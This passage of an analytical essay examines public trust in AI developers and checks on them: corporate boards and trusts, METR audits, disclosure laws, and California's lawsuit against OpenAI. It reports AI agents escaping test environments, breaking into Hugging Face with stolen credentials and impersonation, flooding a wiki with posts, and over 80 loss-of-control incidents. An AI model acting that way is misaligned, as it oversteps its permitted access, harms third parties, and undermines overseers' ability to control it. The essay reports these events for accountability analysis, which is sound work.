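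Comparing different pollsters is riskier still. Fortune (2026) reports an NBC News poll from early March in which 26% of voters had a positive view of AI, compared with 46% in Navigator's October poll. The gap does not show that AI became much more popular in those seven months, because the two percentages do not measure the same thing. In the NBC poll, 28% of respondents gave neither a positive nor a negative view, compared with only 9% in Navigator's.

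### Why use rises while trust does not

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although the figures are not exactly comparable because the question changed slightly. Confidence in AI companies did not rise along with chatbot use. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

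People can reasonably use AI without trusting it. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe loses little if the answer is bad, and can usually tell. People become much more cautious when a mistake would matter. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Some people also use AI without choosing to. Pew found that 60% read the AI summaries above search results.

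Using a chatbot also shows people whether its code runs or its essays read well, but very little about the company that made it, such as whether it skipped a safety test. Pessianzadeh and colleagues studied 230,576 posts about AI on the discussion site Reddit and found that people mostly attributed their trust or distrust to personal experience, and mostly discussed how well the product worked. People who post about AI on Reddit are hardly typical, but the pattern is plausible.

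Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 46% of AI users trust AI at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. This does not necessarily mean that trust will rise as more people use AI. Suppose 30 people in 100 use AI and 60% of them trust it, while only 20% of the other 70 do. Overall trust is then 32%. If 20 of the non-users start using AI for work and nobody changes their mind, overall trust stays at 32%, while trust among users falls to 44% because only 20% of the new users trust it.

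Heavy use doesn't seem to make people want less regulation. In Anthropic's survey, the 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted every institution more, including AI companies. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, slightly more than the 71% of the public overall.

### What people say would help

Americans prefer outside checks on AI companies to the companies' own assurances. In the survey by Vigers and Lall, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to test its own. Brundage and colleagues cite similar polling in support of independent audits. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favoured requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

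When Anthropic asked respondents to choose up to three measures that would make AI serve humanity, 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and only 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. The last figure is much lower than Quinnipiac's 86% because Quinnipiac asked about independent checks alone, while Anthropic's respondents had to choose among several measures.

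Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, yet in an overlapping Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Many people must hold both opinions. They may lack confidence in the government because it has done so little, or they may want rules but doubt that the present administration can write them.

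These answers don't show what would raise trust. In Bentley-Gallup (2024), 57% of respondents said businesses could reduce their concerns about AI by being transparent about using it. But people are poor at predicting what will change their minds, and they can agree with a sensible proposal without committing to anything. Someone who approves of independent testing might hear that a model had passed and assume the company had paid for the result.

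Researchers could test whether audits increase public trust by describing the same AI developer to all participants, telling a randomly chosen half that auditors with access to its internal records had confirmed its safety claims, and comparing the two groups' trust. They could also vary whether the developer had voluntarily disclosed an incident or kept an earlier promise. Very few experiments of this kind, if any, have been done on AI developers. Companies and governments are adopting audits and disclosure rules partly to win public confidence, with almost no evidence that these measures will do so.

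AI audits may not increase public trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study that interviewed American AI auditors about their work. The study concluded that users' trust can fall because auditors' methods vary so much and outsiders know so little about them. This view comes from the auditors, and nobody has tested it on the public.

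### Whether the distrust is deserved

Most Americans already lacked confidence in AI companies in August 2024, before the incidents that critics now cite most often. Those incidents therefore cannot have caused the distrust, though they may have justified it. Many respondents probably based their answers on their opinions of social media companies, or of large corporations generally. That is a reasonable way to judge an unfamiliar industry, but it does not distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

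Brand scores show how little the public distinguishes between AI companies. Morning Consult gives Anthropic and Meta AI the same net trust, +8, although Anthropic's score in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is twice Meta's. Anthropic is much less familiar to the public, with 73% of Americans having no opinion of it, compared with 32% for Meta AI. Among those with an opinion, 65% trust Anthropic and 56% trust Meta AI, a much smaller gap than in the index. A poll cannot determine whether the public's ratings or the index's are wrong.

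## Company boards and outside auditors

People who distrust AI executives could still rely on an AI company if somebody else had the power to overrule those executives and enough access to check what they say. Directors and outside auditors are supposed to play this role. A company's own safety staff cannot, because the executives can dismiss them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. Outsiders usually see little of these changes.

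### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI Group and chooses its own new directors. Its safety and security committee can order OpenAI to hold back a model even if the model meets the company's standards for release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the foundation's board but attends the Group's board meetings only as an observer.

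When OpenAI took its present form in October 2025, every director of the Group, including Sam Altman, was also a director of the foundation. Kolter, unlike most foundation directors, was not on the Group's board. A foundation director who wanted to replace the Group's board would have had to persuade colleagues to replace themselves. If Altman had misled the Group's other directors, he would also have misled most of the people responsible for supervising them.

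The foundation has a financial interest too. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and it planned to spend the money on causes such as curing diseases. None of this goes to the directors personally, but it gives the foundation a reason to want the company to grow quickly.

OpenAI's nonprofit made its best-known attempt to overrule a chief executive in 2023, when it dismissed Altman for four days. The safety committee's record is harder to judge. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI could disclose the number of delays without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

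The terms of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general may also change. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed to list its shares but that "it may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure put investors off. This is speculation, but the company will have the strongest reason to renegotiate the foundation's powers when they cost shareholders money, which is also when those powers will matter most.

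### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no part of the company. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one vacancy in October 2026. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

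Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares, describes the four trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. All four are distinguished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body", which seems fair.

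The Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei was dishonest, they could not dismiss him themselves. They would have to rely on the directors they had chosen, or replace those directors with others willing to act.

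Even the majority is less secure than it sounds, because one of the Trust's four choices needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

### Late appointments

The Trust was slow to use its powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that under the original plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. In 2024 TIME reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel and its incorporation documents, that the Trust would choose three of the five by November that year. In May 2025 the company's website still listed only four directors, and the Trust had chosen just one of them, the software executive Jay Kreps.

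The Trust then appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. By then the board had seven seats, and the Trust's appointees held four of them. The Trust could have had a majority about 17 months earlier.

Kreps resigned the following month. The Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were Amodei and his sister Daniela. Under the charter then in force, Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So during the months that included the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the preparations for the share sale, he could have won a tied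 vote against all three of the Trust's directors.

There is no published evidence that anyone stopped the Trust from filling these seats. It may have struggled to find good candidates without ties to a competitor or customer. But the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and they left a seat empty for months while their majority depended on it.

There is no publicly known case of the Trust stopping or altering one of Anthropic's decisions. Before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, its policy required the board to consult the Trust about changes, and there is no public sign that the trustees objected to this one. They may have agreed with it or argued against it privately. The Trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives it time to intervene through its directors. Outsiders could learn more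 about the Trust's influence if the trustees published their advice, particularly when the company rejected it.

### Who can override the Trust

Before the share sale, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust, according to Fortune. As loops points out, the company's charter did not give them this power, so it must have been in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

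The founders are now the main counterweight. Their company holds a share with 50.1% of the general vote, and any four of the seven founders can decide how to use it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Mowshowitz reads the share filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders get a special class of shares for this purpose, with votes on a few matters and no claim on profits.

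Anthropic's employees could either protect the Trust or help overrule it. The founders would need their support to act against the Trust, and staff who had joined because of the company's mission could refuse. But employees also own ordinary shares, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. If the trustees made a decision that halved the company's value, the people with the power to reverse it would include many employees who had just lost a great deal of money.

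The founders' share lapses if the group that holds it includes fewer than three of them for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees may become more powerful as the founders leave. That is reassuring only if the most dangerous decisions are still many years away, and Amodei does not think they are.

### What a share listing changes

Anthropic's public shareholders do not have the votes to force it to put profit first, which critics often fear will happen at safety-minded companies. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", and a hostile bidder could not win control by buying their shares. Each founder could also give away 98% of their own shares and keep their say. This protects the founders equally from investors who want less caution and those who want more.

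Financial pressure can still reach Anthropic in other ways. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company kept about $117 billion from the sale and had contracts requiring it to pay about $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September, mostly for computing power and buildings. With those bills, it cannot easily go a year without new products. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock without general voting rights, but suppliers' contracts can determine when Anthropic may draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner adds that these contract rights do not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

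A stock market listing does bring more disclosure. Much of what the public knows about the Trust comes from the share filing, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. It is less clear that investors can judge a developer's safety. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which just 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good.

Anthropic's legal duty to the public will be hard to enforce as well. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, which excludes most of the people the mission is supposed to benefit. There is little precedent, since the few listed companies of this kind, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are much smaller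 and do not make anything comparably dangerous.

### What auditors would see

Directors also need reliable information, and a third-party audit could supply it without going through the chief executive. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and examine the internals of models, the way the company trained them, its allocation of computing power and the records of its decisions. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements.

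Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Suppose a company says it delayed a model until its safeguards passed a test. At Level 1, an auditor might check the test report the company supplied. At Level 2, the auditor would look more widely across the organisation, and might compare the report with internal messages, computing records and accounts from the people who ran the test.

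Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, a company's board would receive the full audit report, while the public might get a summary. Such a report could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they relied largely on screenshots from Altman's colleagues. The proposal would also make an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold, because a company can change a model within days.

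Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Such organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. Their experience also makes them well placed to know what evaluators cannot currently see.

### How developers use outside evaluators now

Developers choose who examines them and on what terms, except where a law requires an audit. OpenAI did so when it invited METR to examine it after the Hugging Face break-in.

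Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members had company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

Three weeks later, METR published its first assessment under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason for secrecy, particularly for a company that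 says it wants the industry to slow down, but a company that merely wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

METR's right to disclose that redactions were made, and whether they mattered to its findings, is valuable because readers then know they cannot check the conclusions for themselves. Without that disclosure, they might think the report was complete.

Earlier reviews show that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that a staff survey cited in it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR added that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

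In March, METR (2026) compared the public version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work with a later, unredacted version. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to resemble the later one, so outside review seems to have helped change what Anthropic told the public. METR has no power to stop a release and is not known to have stopped one.

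### METR's independence

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

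The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and can presumably ask it to leave. The staffing complaint also has merit, since six evaluators cannot follow everything at a company that recently moved more than 100 people to safety and security work.

METR has said it relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. In 2024 it received a large grant through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, alleges that METR depends on funders whose wealth includes more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares. This is unconfirmed, and even if it is correct, the financial interest would be indirect and would not show that anyone had influenced a finding.

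Olson reports that sceptics think METR's ties to Anthropic make it unacceptable to competitors. But earlier in the year Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, had let METR test their internal models and read the models' written reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report. Competitors might still object to METR as a permanent inspector with much wider access.

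In 2024, METR said that it had not audited any company and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. Some of the criticism is therefore less about METR's honesty than about Amodei's decision to propose it for a regulator's role.

### Lessons from Enron

A financial auditor's judgement can suffer when the audited company pays the fees. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Even without a bribe, the auditors had a strong reason to give Enron the benefit of the doubt, because a partner who refused to approve its accounts risked losing a client worth $52 million a year. Andersen approved the accounts, and Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of hiding its debts.

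Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but the law reduced the influence of those fees on the auditors' conclusions.

| Auditors of listed American companies | AI evaluators in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent directors hire the auditor and set its fee | The developer chooses its evaluators |
| Auditors may not sell most consulting services to a client or go into business with it | Accenture evaluates Anthropic and is also its business partner |
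| The lead partner on an audit changes every five years | No common rule |
| An auditor must wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a client | No common rule; Joe Benton left Anthropic in August and is joining METR |
| A public board inspects auditors and can punish them | No such board |

These rules reduced the problem but did not end it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, found in 2023 that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

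Accenture's position resembles Andersen's more than METR's does. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm to place evaluators inside Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a partnership to sell services built on Claude and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it, so Accenture stands to gain if customers think Claude is safe. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm, but the two had separated before Enron collapsed.) Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. If every developer paid into a common fund and an outside body assigned the auditors, an auditor would not risk losing its next job by writing a harsh report.

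Taking no fee does not make METR fully independent, because it still needs developers to give it access. If they stopped, METR would lose much of its influence, so the need for access can affect its judgement much as a fee would. METR has admitted that concern about discouraging other developers affected how it drafted the Hugging Face report, which suggests that this pressure is real.

Financial auditors keep most of their evidence confidential too. Investors accept a short opinion from them partly because inspectors can read the auditor's files and courts can punish a false opinion. Nobody has comparable powers over METR, so its readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is still an improvement, since METR has much less to gain from a favourable answer. The lack of oversight is why Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board.

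### Boards, auditors and the three charges

The board is the natural remedy for a dishonest chief executive, and both OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's Trust have some power to bring about a dismissal. Their weakness is a lack of information. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the authority to act but had little evidence that they had checked themselves. METR can gather evidence but cannot dismiss anyone. The White House accord of September 2026 would address this by having an auditor report to a committee of the board. That could work well if the directors, not the chief executive, chose the auditor.

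Audits are better suited to checking whether a company is reckless, because an auditor can look for the same failure across many teams and decisions. An auditor in OpenAI's offices in June 2026 might have noticed that one team knew about the agents' message board while the people restarting the tests did not. OpenAI's safety committee could then have stopped the tests, if its powers extend to unreleased models.

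Boards and outside audits do little about bad incentives while they apply to one company at a time. Directors can accept a loss for the sake of safety, but they can't make a competitor do the same. In the race model of Han and colleagues, two careful firms stay careful in a single round only if outsiders detect more than half of all corner-cutting. Audits could raise the detection rate that far if every developer had them and customers or regulators acted on the results. So far, the companies that volunteer have the better records. The four developers that let METR test their internal models for its Frontier Risk Report were also the four with the highest grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

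## Disclosure laws, regulators and lawsuits

A developer cannot opt out of a law the way it can usually end an arrangement with an outside evaluator. California, New York and the European Union have turned some of the industry's voluntary commitments into legal duties, most of them duties to disclose. None of the three requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. State attorneys general have also begun suing AI developers under much older laws. California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, has already revealed information that the new disclosure laws had not.

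### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their tests for catastrophic risk whenever they release a new model. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation.

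The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers a large developer's statements about whether it follows its own framework. The law excuses a false statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith.

Under SB 53, a company that violates its own framework faces the same penalty as one that lies, but it can change the framework at any time, even to drop a commitment, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect and published the change with reasons, which is all the law would have required. The commitment may not have been legally binding, because Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

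The law covers internal deployment. A company's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The company must also send a summary of any assessment of this risk to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it proposes. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. An earlier version also required independent audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not.

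No company is publicly known to have been penalised under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high-risk for hacking, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI told Fortune that it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. If that defence holds, companies benefit from keeping the wording of their frameworks vague.

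### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text follows California's SB 53 closely, including on false statements and internal use, but it requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

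The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do this.

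Companies don't have to sign the code, but signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal is weaker evidence of recklessness than it might seem.

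The EU's disclosure rules mainly cover what companies tell regulators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) points out that California's SB 53 makes developers publish their reports, while the EU AI Act makes them disclose similar information directly to the authorities. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company for giving it false or misleading information, but not for publishing a misleading blog post about safety. European consumer law might apply to the blog post.

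| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| False safety statement | Illegal unless reasonable and in good faith | Illegal | Illegal if made to the regulator |
| Abandoned promise | Allowed if the company publishes the change and its reasons | Much the same | A company may leave the code but must still obey the Act |
| Internal deployment | Covered, through confidential summaries | Covered | Largely outside the Act unless the model goes on the market |
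| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Enforcement | No known penalty | Begins in January 2027 | Fines possible since August 2026; none known |

The EU's AI Act has a serious gap on internal deployment. It applies to models that a company puts on the market, and it exempts research and testing before then. What OpenAI called an "internal-only research model" carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. The Act may not cover that model if OpenAI never puts it on the market.

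All these laws also define incidents narrowly. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model has to report this only if someone is killed or hurt, if the damage is catastrophic, or if the model deceived the company to escape monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the attack.

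The code has a similar problem, because its deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm. In September 2026 outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the posts fit neither category cleanly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. If so, the law probably allowed them to keep quiet.

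### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about it. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not yet proved them.

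Bonta did not base the case on SB 53. His first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, he alleges that OpenAI acted unlawfully by creating a public nuisance and unfairly by building highly capable models without safeguards to match. The alleged fraudulent practices include OpenAI's statements about safety and its agents' use of stolen credentials and impersonation to get into other people's systems.

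Under this law, California can win its fraud claim by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, without proving that anyone lied. A victory would therefore be good evidence that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, but much weaker evidence that a particular executive knew they were.

The outcome of California's lawsuit will depend heavily on what OpenAI promised. *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* (Arntz, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not monitor its models' reasoning live in the environments where the trouble occurred. OpenAI has admitted that it lacked live monitoring of this kind in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but it could still argue that its promise covered other systems or described a plan. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked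 websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) says the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, so the court may have to decide how literally the public should take such a document.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal concept covering conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Bonta argues that the break-ins obstructed people's free use of their property, and that unsafe testing endangers everyone with a device connected to the internet. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks working full-time on repairs, according to the complaint. That is clear harm to one company, but it is less obvious that the public as a whole has suffered a nuisance, and OpenAI will presumably argue that a risk of future attacks is not enough.

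The complaint also contains at least one disputed fact. It says that OpenAI claims to have first learned of its loss of control when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's published timeline, one of its own alerts went off the day before it realised that its agents were responsible.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 disclosed

The most damaging allegation is that OpenAI told the public about only some of the incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 such incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts the number disclosed at 28.

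This is still an allegation, but OpenAI could easily refute a false claim about what it told the state, and its public reply does not dispute the number. It is less clear what the number means, because nobody has defined how serious a loss of control must be to count. One incident could involve a single agent visiting a forbidden website or hundreds attacking a company. The Stochastic Parrot's *California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), a machine-written comparison of 14 news reports, found that the reported number of agents in the July attack alone ranged from two to about 700, depending on what each outlet counted. Some of the undisclosed cases may have been trivial, and a list describing each in a sentence would show whether OpenAI withheld any serious ones.

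Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give him the details. He sent the company a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that it replied mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Vinyas thinks stonewalling would be "pretty damning" for a company that publicly praises transparency. That seems right if OpenAI did stonewall, but the state sued only 47 days after the subpoena, and companies often argue for longer than that about what they must hand over. The court can read the subpoena and OpenAI's answers, which would settle most of this dispute.

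OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour, including by publishing independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

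Anthropic and Meta have announced incidents similar to OpenAI's. This weakens the charge that OpenAI is unusually reckless, but it does little to answer the charge that OpenAI misled people, because a company should describe a problem accurately even if it is common. The announcements also don't establish that other developers had as many incidents as OpenAI, since California has published no comparable count for them.

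### What the penalty would amount to

The state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, or up to $5,000 per violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly $13 billion, so it took in that much about every 16 minutes.

The court would have to find 26,000 violations for the penalty to reach 1% of that revenue, or $130 million, and 260,000 for it to reach 10%. OpenAI has grown since then, and if its revenue has doubled, the number of violations needed to reach each percentage has doubled too.

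Those totals are possible because judges have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a violation. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack were a violation, the maximum penalty would be $88 million. Counting the people who saw a misleading statement could produce a far larger sum. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers, the maximum would be $5 billion. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after counting about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeal court reduced this to $302 million.

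SB 53 would allow much larger penalties per violation. Eighty violations at $1 million each would come to $80 million. Bonta has not explained publicly why he chose the older law, but it has no good-faith exception, and it lets him seek other remedies in addition to money.

### Court orders and surrendered profits

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers illegal and to end the nuisance. Such an order could require OpenAI not to run tests until it can contain and monitor them properly. If that stopped testing for a month and cost the company even a tenth of a month's revenue, it would lose about $108 million, as much as the maximum penalty for nearly 22,000 violations. OpenAI also could not just pay a penalty and continue as before, because a company that disobeys a court order can face further penalties and contempt proceedings.

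Abatement can also be expensive. In 2014 a California judge ordered three former makers of lead paint to put $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. They appealed and eventually settled for $305 million. The comparison with AI developers is loose, because those companies had sold a product that was still poisoning children, but the case shows that a nuisance claim can cost a company far more than a fixed penalty.

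The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. In principle, this remedy best fits the complaint about incentives. If a court takes away what a company gained by saving time on testing, the company has no financial reason to test carelessly. But the gain is very hard to measure, because the state would have to show how much of a model's profit came from careless testing. OpenAI also lost money overall in 2025, so its lawyers can question whether there were any profits to surrender.

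Vinyas calls the injunction that California wants somewhat underspecified, and the orders the state seeks may also come too late to matter. Garrett Baker, replying to the summary, doubts that the case will have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before trial. A trial could be years away, while OpenAI releases new models every few months. The company can also change course within days. According to the complaint, as reported by Headwaters Wire, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it six days later, on 1 October.

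The lawsuit may be most useful for the evidence it produces. The state can demand internal messages and question OpenAI's staff under oath, including those who let the tests continue on 27 June. METR's investigation did not cover those decisions.

### Other lawsuits

Eight states besides California announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Those cases are mostly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, including claims that it harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. According to Vinyas, most of the other states use the agent incidents to argue that OpenAI deceived its customers, whereas California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public as the victims.

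Florida's suit goes further by naming Sam Altman as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and safety policies. If other states did the same, executives could no longer assume that their companies would bear all the legal consequences of their decisions. But Florida will need evidence of what Altman himself did, beyond the fact that he is chief executive.

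In November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, so the criticism that California singled out OpenAI does not apply to their case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that all five are building systems they cannot control. It seeks a court order, not damages. Private groups have a harder task than Bonta because they can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property themselves.

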